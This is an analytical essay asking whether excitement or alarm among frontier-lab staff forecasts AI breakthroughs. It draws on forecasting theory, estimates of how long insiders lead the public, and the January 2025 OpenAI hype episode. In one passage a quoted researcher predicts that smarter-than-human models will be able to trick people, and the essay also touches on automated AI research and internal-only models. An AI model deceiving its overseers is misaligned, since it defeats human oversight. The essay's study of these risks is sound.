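# Does excitement inside AI labs predict AI progress?

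## What it would mean for lab mood to predict AI progress

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Their employees usually use a new model, or at least see its test results, before the public does. Outsiders know this, so they watch for changes in the staff's tone and try to infer what is coming. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, and readers began guessing when the next Astra model would come out, some of them using numerology.

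In a more serious version of the inference, the staff of an AI company start to sound elated over a week or two. They joke online about how fast everything is moving and tell friends that they are stunned, but they give no details. Outsiders believed they were seeing roughly this at OpenAI in January 2025. Should someone with no other information expect a breakthrough? The answer depends partly on facts about AI companies and partly on what the words in the question mean, and it is easier to start with the words.

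### Terms

Here, an *insider* is someone who works at a company that trains frontier models and has access to unreleased models or results. This excludes investors, reporters and anonymous accounts that claim inside knowledge. It includes both chief executives and junior engineers, who see different things because companies keep some projects closed even to their own employees. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive.

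*Lab mood* is the shared feeling of insiders about how fast AI is progressing. It can be excitement, gloom or alarm, and in late 2026 a good deal of it was alarm. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It is harder to tell how widely insiders shared this alarm. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. People who talk to a reporter may also differ from colleagues who keep quiet. This would be a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the people one hears from are not typical of the group.

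The mood inside a lab can be bad while progress is fast. *The Lab Vibepocalypse*, a newsletter post from 2026, opens by observing that AI progress was going well, "maybe too well", while the atmosphere at the frontier labs had never been worse. Mills's sources similarly said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the speed of the advances was part of what frightened them. Anyone using lab mood as evidence therefore has to decide beforehand which moods count, because looking only for cheerfulness may miss the signal, and counting every strong emotion will always produce one.

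A *breakthrough* is a gain in AI capability clearly larger than one would have expected from the public trend, so what counts as one depends heavily on how one draws the trend. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. He had found the proof with an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude. This was plainly a breakthrough compared with what AI researchers expected two years earlier. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, whose median guess was that AI would not solve a problem of that rank until about 2054. The case is less clear when the proof is compared with the trend of October 2026, because by then AI had already solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Todd had the same difficulty with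 his own forecasts. Early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace of recent AI progress would last or fall back, so he often put his numbers halfway between the two trends, and they came out too low. Someone who had forecast from the faster trend would have counted fewer of the same results as breakthroughs.

A *leading indicator*, a term from the study of business cycles, is a measure that moves before the thing it predicts. As used here, it must also add information to what is already public. Economists distinguish it from coincident indicators, such as employment or production, which The Conference Board (2022), a business research organisation, describes as defining the cycle itself. *Leading Economic Indicators*, a set of teaching slides from the University at Albany, describes a third kind, lagging indicators, which only confirm that a turning point has passed. Lab mood could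 be any of these. Staff may be elated because they have tried something the public has not (leading), because a launch is going well that day (coincident), or because customers have already responded (lagging). In Buck's telling, the reception of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. Any excitement inside OpenAI over that reception came afterwards and could not have predicted it.

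### Feeling, impression and forecast

"People at the lab are excited" often stands in for one of three statements. The first is a report of a feeling, which no one can later find true or false. The second is an impression of what a model can do now, such as an engineer's remark that "this model does my job". The engineer may be wrong, perhaps because the model does only the easy two thirds of the job, but outsiders can test the claim once the model is released. The third is a dated forecast, which names a quantity, a time and ideally a probability.

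Mills's article shows how easily feelings, impressions of capability and forecasts can be confused. The fear is a feeling. The statement that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones is a fairly definite impression of capability. A researcher's prediction that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" sounds like a forecast, but it begins with an "if" and has no date, so nothing that happens in 2027 could count against it.

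For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored survey respondents' numerical forecasts for several benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. We can learn from both the accurate forecast and the miss.

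Forecasts of this kind also let readers check a forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person calls many things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and two fell outside, both because he expected slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to say much about his calibration. Elation can't be checked this way because it comes with no stated confidence.

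An accurate impression can also lead to a bad forecast. An engineer who sees a model write most of a team's code has learned something true about the model. But the model's effect on the software industry in three years depends on many other things too. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, make this point with self-driving cars, where one factor was how far societies would tolerate experiments on public roads. They think that technical people overrate the technical side of such questions, which makes them overconfident.

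People who listen to insiders can make the same leap. In March 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein told his podcast audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably two or three years away. His guest defined AGI as a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, complained in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein gave little reason for this forecast beyond a good experience with one AI product and the word of people in industry and government. Marcus put the chance of AGI in that time at "almost zero", a forecast that can be checked by March 2028.

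### Three tests for a leading indicator

Economists have long dealt with signals that seemed to predict something and then stopped. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, lists six criteria that the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, used to choose its indicators. They include how consistently a series has turned before the economy did, how regularly its movements have matched the economy's, how much noise it contains and how promptly the figures appear. Adapted to AI companies, these criteria suggest three tests.

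To predict a breakthrough, lab mood has to come before it. It can do so only by as much as the *information lead*, the time by which insiders know a fact before outsiders do. People who disagree about almost everything else here give similar estimates of this lead. Buck, who takes inside information seriously, guesses that a job at a frontier company would be about as useful for making AI go well as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. His estimate includes the value of knowing about safety work as well as capabilities. Narayanan and colleagues, who want people to stop deferring to insiders, put the lead at a few months at most, which they consider minor for a three-year forecast. It would matter much more for a forecast of next quarter's model, so lab mood might be informative about the next release and nearly useless about 2030.

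The consistency of an indicator's lead matters as well as its length, and Zarnowitz's scoring accounts for how much the leads vary around their average. If elation came two weeks before one breakthrough and a year before another, an outsider could do little with it, because AI moves so fast that something impressive will happen within a year anyway.

Lab mood also has to differ between times when a breakthrough is coming and times when none is. Vivid anecdotes help least here, because people remember the excitement before a famous release and forget the excitement before a dull one. To measure an indicator's conformity, Zarnowitz counts how many phases of the business cycle it matched and also scores its "extra" movements, which have no counterpart in the economy. Even established indexes produce these false signals. The leading index The Conference Board describes typically falls before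 recessions but sometimes falls when none follows. A fair count for AI companies would have to include the elated months that no breakthrough followed and the breakthroughs that arrived while staff were gloomy or bored.

The *likelihood ratio* expresses the same idea as a single number. It is the probability of hearing a report of excitement if a breakthrough is coming, divided by the probability of hearing it if none is. If staff are just as likely to sound thrilled before an ordinary release as before a breakthrough, the ratio is one, and the report is not evidence either way, even if the staff are sincere. The further the ratio rises above one, the more strongly the report suggests a breakthrough.

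Even a good ratio has to be combined with a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in general, before one considers any particular evidence. If breakthroughs are rare in any given month, most elated months may still pass without one, even though elation is more common before breakthroughs than at other times. An outsider should settle on a base rate before hearing an exciting report, and that rate depends on how strictly they define a breakthrough.

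Finally, lab mood has to add to what public benchmarks already show. For instance, the evaluation group METR publishes *time horizons*, which measure the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. A stricter version uses an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected the stricter measure to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and according to Todd it got there in April. Anyone following these figures could see that progress was faster than expected, without knowing people at an AI company. If staff grew more excited that spring for the same reason, their excitement added nothing to the public figures.

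Zarnowitz also warns that indicators combined into one should differ from each other, because including several measurements of the same variable counts it more than once. Ten engineers amazed by the same demonstration are closer to one observation than to ten, and so are ten posts reacting to the same rumour.

His figures are also a reason for modest expectations. On scales from 0 to 100, the 47 leading series in his table averaged 57 for smoothness (the absence of noise), against 87 for the 18 roughly coincident ones. The leading series also scored lower on timing and conformity. Professionals collected these economic series over decades, whereas outsiders hear about lab mood at irregular intervals, from whoever happens to be talking. Lab mood would score badly on another of the six criteria, how well a series measures what it is supposed to measure.

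### Two starting positions

People have one of two strong intuitions about this question, and both appeared in comments under *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter thought it was reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars would be in five years. Another replied that carmakers have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because governments set priorities and subsidies partly based on such claims.

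The first intuition is that insiders have seen evidence that outsiders have not. For example, the model that produced the Riemann proof was not available to the public. On this view, an outsider who dismisses the people with access is throwing away data, like a patient who won't ask a doctor about a scan because doctors earn money from treatment. Recent results also support the insiders. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

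The opposing intuition is that people are always excited about what they build, and gain from saying so. Narayanan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They grant that insiders know about unreleased models, but point out that several companies are near the front and some publish their work, so little stays private for long. They add that academia has as much technical expertise as industry, and that when whistleblowers came forward, after years of insiders warning that they knew alarming things, they relied mostly on the same speculation as everybody else, at least about the safety of the models themselves. They consider these advantages small and the insiders' commercial interest obvious. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who promoted ever-larger models while OpenAI needed to raise money for them, and began to talk about the limits of that approach once he ran a start-up with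 far less capital. Marcus likewise asks how else the industry could justify its valuations. *Against credulous AI hype*, a 2026 essay, applies the argument to Anthropic's claims about a powerful unreleased model, and suggests that the company may have been building excitement before its stock market listing.

Commercial interest can easily explain elation inside AI labs and, with a little more effort, alarm. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, lists the suspicions that AI companies invite when they warn about their own products: marketing, blame-shifting, and an attempt to capture regulators. He calls the companies flawed messengers but still thinks the warnings deserve to be taken seriously. The suspicious reading fits nearly every mood a company could display, so by itself it cannot separate a well-founded mood from an unfounded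 one. It also fits some people poorly, such as Jacob Coxon, the young researcher at the center of the column, who publicly announced his resignation from Anthropic. His resignation is hard to explain as promotion for the company, though it does not prove that he had seen anything outsiders had not.

The most useful remark in the exchange about cars came from a commenter who would ignore chief executives but listen to workers and technicians, especially off the record, and still expect some bias. Both sides' best evidence, though, is about the chief executives. Narayanan and colleagues criticise industry leaders' public track record, including a decade of promises about self-driving cars, and Todd scores more kindly a set of forecasts that industry leaders also made in public. Todd's 18 months were also a period of unusually fast progress, so any optimist would have done well, with or without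 access to an unreleased model.

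## What lab staff know before the public does

How much lab mood can add to the public figures depends on how much insiders know that outsiders don't, and how long it takes outsiders to find out. Buck estimates that delay at 2.5 months.

### The crystal ball

Buck compares two ways of becoming better informed: taking a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would learn private information, and having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know at a later date, including what he would hear through rumours. He would find the two equally useful if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

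He reached this estimate by judging how much extra an employee learns in each of three areas: safety work, model capabilities, and the algorithms and architecture behind the models. It is a personal guess, and he writes that he is "not very sure" about it. He asked some AI company staff, and their median view was similar, but he doesn't say how many he asked. He would like someone to do a proper survey.

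Insiders' lead also depends on which outsider is guessing. Buck often talks to researchers at frontier companies. Most tell him only what their employers would approve of, though a few have told him things that sounded like leaks. Someone who relies on the news is further behind than he is, so insiders' lead over that person is longer than 2.5 months.

The number measures how much the job's inside information is worth overall, not how far ahead of the public staff are. The crystal ball covers every company and the job covers only one, so an employee might know about their own company's next model half a year early, know nothing special about its rivals, and still value the job at 2.5 months. Buck also weighted the areas by how much they matter for safety. He thinks the most important private knowledge concerns how companies train models to behave well and how they deal with problems when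 models don't, with capabilities second. On capabilities alone, he doubts that staff still learn things much sooner than outsiders, because companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. As an estimate of how early staff know about a breakthrough, 2.5 months may therefore be too long for an ordinary model, and it is too short for several famous ones.

### Past leads

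GPT-4 is the clearest case of a finished model that only insiders knew about. OpenAI completed its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before releasing it. Buck would have liked to know during those months that the model was qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected. By his count, OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, starting from the first reports of the project, then known as Q*.

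Companies sometimes withhold a model without keeping it secret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the top school mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* at the time that the public would not get this model for months, but the public already knew about it. Anthropic had no plans to release its Mythos model when it published the model's test results, one month after starting to use it internally. Lab staff lose their information lead on a model's abilities when the company announces them, even if nobody outside can try the model yet.

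Insiders have also learned about training methods before the public. OpenAI at first said little about how it trained models to reason in written steps using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. If so, its staff didn't realise they had a lead, so they wouldn't have been excited about having one.

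Some of what lab staff learn early is disappointing. Buck believes OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. If their mood had reflected this knowledge, they would have been a little gloomy.

The Chinchilla scaling laws, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, describe how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the laws before DeepMind published them, though he doesn't say how long before. He says the laws would have been useful for predicting AI progress. Such knowledge helps a forecaster more than a look at one model, because it applies to every model trained afterwards.

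Lab staff may have their longest lead over the public on ideas. In a reply to Buck's post, one reader wrote that people inside a lab think about and work on a direction years before the lab knows that it will succeed. The reader found this a much better signal than Twitter posts, but conceded that some of the ideas never work and that labs neglect others that turn out to be important. Excitement about an idea could therefore come years before a breakthrough, or no breakthrough could follow. Zarnowitz's scoring of economic indicators would penalise such excitement for both its irregular timing and its false signals.

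### When insiders were surprised

ChatGPT's reception in late 2022 surprised its makers and people like Buck, who had already talked to chatbots based on language models. They knew roughly what the technology could do, but access to the model gave them little help in predicting how the public would respond.

DeepSeek V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, was much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies, who were outsiders to DeepSeek. Gossip partly makes up for being an outsider, since Buck often hears about one AI company from friends at another, but it evidently didn't prepare those employees for DeepSeek. Another reader of his post suggested that working at a lab can even make people less perceptive, because staff who are sure that they and their colleagues hold the key to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

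Insiders can also have measurements of a new model and still not know what it will do. For example, they can see its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that labs rarely share this kind of data. Staff who can see the loss therefore have some idea of a model's general strength before the later stages of training begin, but specific abilities are harder to foresee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This fits with the shock among researchers that Mills's sources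 described.

### What changes the length of the lead

Competition shortens the time between lab staff seeing a model and the public seeing it. Buck thinks OpenAI's advantage has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that it probably couldn't risk holding back a leading model for seven months again. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one lab trains an impressive model and deploys it widely, then the others work out what it did and catch up. In this account the copying follows deployment, so a model that a company keeps to itself should be harder to copy.

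If AI speeds up one company's own research enough to put it far ahead of its rivals, Buck expects that company to have less reason to hurry to release its best models. It could use them internally and sell weaker ones, leaving outsiders least informed when they most needed to know. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues against holding models back, because a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react.

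Caution can also lengthen the lead. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases, and people at both OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic said it had also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work, but that kind of delay doesn't lengthen the lead, because its own staff have to wait for the model too.

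Secrecy between teams reduces how far ahead of the public most employees are, but not how far ahead the company is. An engineer may be excited about one project and know nothing about a more important one on another team. Some information does leave the companies, since California's SB 53 already requires them to report every three months to the state's emergency services office on the risks of models they use internally. Buck considers this a weak form of transparency and thinks the leading company will probably become more opaque overall.

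### How far ahead the labs were in late 2026

Buck wrote before Anthropic began to describe a series of models it was keeping for internal use. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time. But according to Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and said it was a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to the first version of Mythos.

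METR published better figures in November, from an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. In *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速*, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) lists the models that METR named and their scores on the AECI, an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October, scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest public model on the list.

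dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reads METR's graph as showing a rise of 29 points a year. At that rate, the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between public models and Model 2 or an early version of Model 3 of the same date is about three weeks of progress. Model 4's gap of 4.1 points is about seven weeks.

A seven-week gap is hard to reconcile with the claim by Mills's sources that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. The sources may have been exaggerating, or they may have meant newer models, since Mills published almost three weeks after METR did. The index may also understate the gap, because 新智元 reports that Model 4 is almost too strong for the existing tests, and a test that is too easy can't separate two very strong models.

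The pace of progress probably also explains part of the difference. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. On the AECI, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate. At the earlier rate, the 4.1 points between Opus 5.5 and Model 4 would have taken more than three months. An employee who is seven weeks ahead of the public now has seen as much new progress as one who was three months ahead in early 2025.

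Insiders had a much longer lead on pretraining results. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He said that publishing it had taken some thought because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI could see this change for up to nine months before anyone outside saw the figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as long-awaited evidence from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving.

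gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, that the jump largely matches what well-informed outsiders already knew. They knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and they had heard Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describe a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. Most of the models in the record were also public, so anyone could try them without knowing their loss. Only the last point, an internal model with a lower loss than any public one, showed a capability that outsiders had not yet seen. The shape of the curve is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI admits that it had little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

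Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research took about three months to become public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up, but less than a doubling. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. Outsiders learned this in November. That month, they also learned from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

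Lab staff can see evidence that the public can't, but even people with full access can disagree about what it shows. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

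Buck's estimate of 2.5 months is therefore still a fairly good rough average. Anthropic's unreleased models were three to seven weeks ahead of released ones on general ability, while some of the evidence about training and research speed stayed private for three to nine months. The main change is that a month now brings about twice as much progress, at least at Anthropic.

### How far ahead lab mood could look

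Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If unreleased models follow the same trend, the models that lab staff see *L* months before the public would have time horizons 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as those of public models.

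| Information lead | Example | Task length, relative to public models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Model 2, by dprkay's conversion | 1.1 times |
| 7 weeks | Model 4, by the same conversion | 1.4 times |
| 2.5 months | Buck's estimate | 1.6 times |
| 7 months | GPT-4's wait for release, at today's pace | 3.8 times |

An outsider could predict an increase of 40% or 60% in a couple of months by extending the public trend, so an increase of that size would not be a breakthrough in the sense used here. It would still impress anyone who used the models every day, so staff could be thrilled by it and describe their models truthfully without giving outsiders any new information.

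The mood inside a lab can improve a forecast only when progress has departed from its trend and the public hasn't yet noticed. For an ordinary model, that window is a few weeks to three months, minus the time the mood takes to reach outsiders. It could be seven to ten months if a company keeps an important model or method to itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and o1. Beyond that, staff have promising ideas and a good view of current research, but they are forecasting like everyone else. Elation inside a lab in December 2026 might well concern a model that the public will hear about by March. It would tell us much about the autumn of 2027 only if the company were keeping an important advance secret for unusually long.

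## How lab mood reaches outsiders: OpenAI in January 2025

Outsiders rarely see lab staff at work, so they learn about the mood from posts, essays, news reports and gossip, and people choose what to pass on at every step. In January 2025, all of these channels were busy with talk about OpenAI within a span of about three weeks, and enough time has passed to compare that talk with the results.

Staff had an obvious reason to be excited. In December 2024, OpenAI had demonstrated o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. According to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), o3 scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath problems, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. The public knew this too, so the mood in January was useful to outsiders only if they could learn something from it beyond o3's scores.

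### Who passes the mood on

Posts under a real name are the easiest to trust, because readers can check where the writer works. But writers filter what they post, knowing that their employer, its rivals and the press may read it. They can usually show that they are impressed but not say by what. In January 2025, the OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer wrote that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The Decoder, in *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), took this as a sign that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. Readers had no way to tell whether McAleer was half joking.

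How much of a lab's mood reaches outsiders also depends on the lab. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen noticed that Anthropic's staff were saying little at the time, and attributed this to better "message discipline". In the same comment, under the LessWrong post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, he quoted an analyst who had heard that Anthropic had an internal reasoning model better than o3. If so, Anthropic had the stronger model even though its staff were saying less than OpenAI's.

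Some employees post under a pseudonym. The best known is roon, whom Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) identifies as an OpenAI employee. A pseudonym gives the writer more room to joke and exaggerate, which makes it harder for readers to tell what is meant literally. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #100* quotes roon predicting "the AlphaZero moment for literally everything", a reference to the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. Only regular readers of roon's posts could judge whether this prediction was unusual for roon.

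Posts from anonymous accounts that only pretend to be insiders are not evidence of the mood inside a lab, because their writers have no access and post whatever attracts attention. These accounts can still look well informed, because a large lab always has something new coming. Intelligencer's *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad* describes one that promised in August 2024 that AGI was about to arrive, adding a strawberry emoji and the words "Tonight, we evolve." Strawberry was the rumoured name of an OpenAI reasoning project. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Altman posted a picture of strawberries from his garden that month and then interacted with an anonymous strawberry-themed account, which outsiders could easily have mistaken for confirmation. OpenAI released o1 in September, which was a real advance but not AGI.

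Journalists can check that an unnamed source works at the lab, which gives readers some protection against impostors. But the source chooses what to reveal and the journalist chooses what to print, so nobody writes about an ordinary week. Readers don't learn who the source is or what they saw, and they seldom learn how many colleagues would agree.

Staff speak more freely among friends because they worry less about how a remark will look. Their remarks quickly lose detail as people repeat them, and people are more likely to repeat a striking remark than a report that work is much as usual. An outsider may also hear one engineer's remark from three people and think that three engineers said it.

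An executive's essay gives one person's view, polished and written with a company to promote. It leaves out everyone else's doubts and disagreements. But executives publish often enough for outsiders to compare their statements over time. In November 2024, Altman said he could see a path on which OpenAI's work kept compounding. By January, he was writing that he was confident OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. Gwern noticed this change in tone and treated it as evidence.

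### Gwern's explanation

In mid-January, Gwern wrote that OpenAI's staff had suddenly become "almost euphorically" optimistic. He suggested that they had watched their models improve from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to o3 and whatever came after it, and saw no sign that the improvement would stop.

Gwern proposed that a lab can use each reasoning model to train a better one. A reasoning model writes out many steps before answering, and most of its attempts at a hard problem fail. When an attempt reaches the right answer, the lab can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. That model finds similar answers more directly and can solve harder problems, and its successes become training data for the model after it. Gwern thought much of the point of o1 was to produce this data, and that selling the model to customers mattered less.

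He compared the process to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose playing strength kept rising during training. A Go program plays better immediately if it searches through more moves, but the gains soon shrink. To keep improving it, its developers have to train a better player on the results of the search. DeepMind eventually had a superhuman program that took little compute to run.

If Gwern was right, the strongest model in such a series might be so expensive to run that a lab would rather keep it private and use it to train smaller models for sale. Outsiders would then never see the models in between, and staff mood might be one of the few signs that they existed. Gwern thought staff might even feel that they had "broken out", and that o4 or o5 could automate AI research and do the remaining work.

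After the comment spread widely, he added that he did not think OpenAI had built AGI or was about to, and that he was only "trying to figure out what they think". He said this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once and shock everyone, after which progress would return to normal. He wanted to see whether skills learned on one kind of problem would carry over to very different ones.

There was good reason to doubt that they would. A lab can easily check a numerical answer or run a piece of code, so it knows which attempts to keep, but a marketing plan is much harder to score. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, another essay from January 2025, also attributes the excitement to o1 and o3, but notes that the two models mostly didn't seem better than earlier ones at problems without clear right answers.

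Others who retold Gwern's comment blurred the difference between what he believed and what he thought the staff believed. Gwern had written that there "may be a sense" at OpenAI of having broken out, but Nolan wrote that Gwern "theorized" that the company may have done so. The news site Cyber Daily mistakenly attributed to Gwern a sentence from Axios about excited OpenAI staff, which he had quoted only to say that it was not part of his evidence. Cyber Daily also joined the sentence to his explanation, which made it look like his main observation.

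### How optimism became a rumour

Meanwhile, a more dramatic story was spreading on Twitter. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, traced how it developed. Several accounts that claimed or implied links to OpenAI began to say that a new model had finished training and that its abilities had frightened the company's researchers. They hinted that the model was an "innovator", a stage on OpenAI's scale of progress towards AGI. Gwern's comment went viral at about the same time and seemed to support their claims.

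Then news came out about GPT-4b micro, a specialised OpenAI model that had suggested improvements to proteins used in making stem cells. As far as Ruthenis could tell, only then did the accounts begin to say that their secret model had produced an innovation in health and longevity. After the news, their earlier vague talk of "innovators" looked like inside knowledge. They later promised superintelligence in "weeks, not years". One account, Satoshi, claimed he could leak secrets because he was blackmailing senior people at OpenAI.

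On Friday, January 17, Noam Brown, a leading researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, complained publicly of "vague AI hype". He wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but plenty of unsolved research problems, and that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence.

Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would announce a breakthrough in the coming weeks: "Ph.D.-level super-agents" that could do complex human tasks. Its sources worked in the US government and at leading AI companies. It also reported that several OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked by recent progress". Axios therefore learned of their mood through those friends, directly or through others. It didn't say how many staff felt this way or what progress they meant.

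Axios warned that the AI world was full of hype and quoted Brown's complaint, but Ruthenis still thought the article misleading. He correctly pointed out that no statement by anyone at OpenAI backed up the claim about super-agents, which Axios had supported with a quotation from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He also inferred from Axios's partnership with OpenAI that the two had coordinated the story, but a partnership is weak evidence of that.

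The article's most concrete fact was that Altman would give US officials a closed-door briefing on January 30. The briefing was hardly secret, though it sounded like a leak. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025), a newsletter had reportedly described the meeting a week earlier. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had announced the meeting when it published its plan for the American AI economy.

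On Monday, January 20, Altman wrote that Twitter hype was "out of control again". He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He added that the company had "some very cool stuff" coming, but asked people to cut their expectations "100x". Ruthenis reports that the hype accounts deflated after this.

Altman's critics thought he had helped to cause the hype he was complaining about. Meyer recalled that less than three weeks earlier Altman had posted a six-word story, "Near the singularity; unclear which side." Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #101* quotes an open letter from an enthusiast called Chubby, who told Altman that the hype came from him and his employees and that he had insulted the community by blaming them for it. Even so, Altman's complaint was probably the best evidence about OpenAI that month, because he was in a position to know, he wrote under his own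 name, and anyone could have proved him wrong within weeks.

### Which staff were euphoric?

One reader asked Gwern which OpenAI employees he meant, and said there was no proof that the accounts making the wildest claims belonged to insiders. According to the reader, confirmed employees either stay silent or "carefully deflate the hype", and roon was no more excitable than usual. The reader saw little reason to suppose that OpenAI was secretly letting junior staff leak the truth, when the posts could just as well have come from people seeking attention.

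Gwern then listed his evidence, which came from Altman, roon, Brown, Ilya Sutskever, Will Bryk, Miles Brundage and an account called Apples, along with private conversations and what he took to be echoes at other labs. He explicitly excluded three of the anonymous hype accounts, so the reader's argument against those accounts did not apply to his case.

The list is still weak evidence of a whole company's mood. Sutskever and Brundage had both left OpenAI in 2024. Of the others, only Altman, roon and Brown were clearly working there, and Brown soon complained about hype. Gwern's best evidence may have been the private conversations, which nobody else could check.

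But the reader was also wrong to suggest that confirmed staff had shown no excitement. McAleer had made his remark about superintelligence under his own name, and Altman had published his confident essay. Most likely, Gwern and the reader were looking at different things. Some people at OpenAI were more optimistic after o3 and said so in December and early January. The story of a frightening new breakthrough came from accounts with no known connection to the company. By the time the Axios article appeared, an outsider could easily have confused the two.

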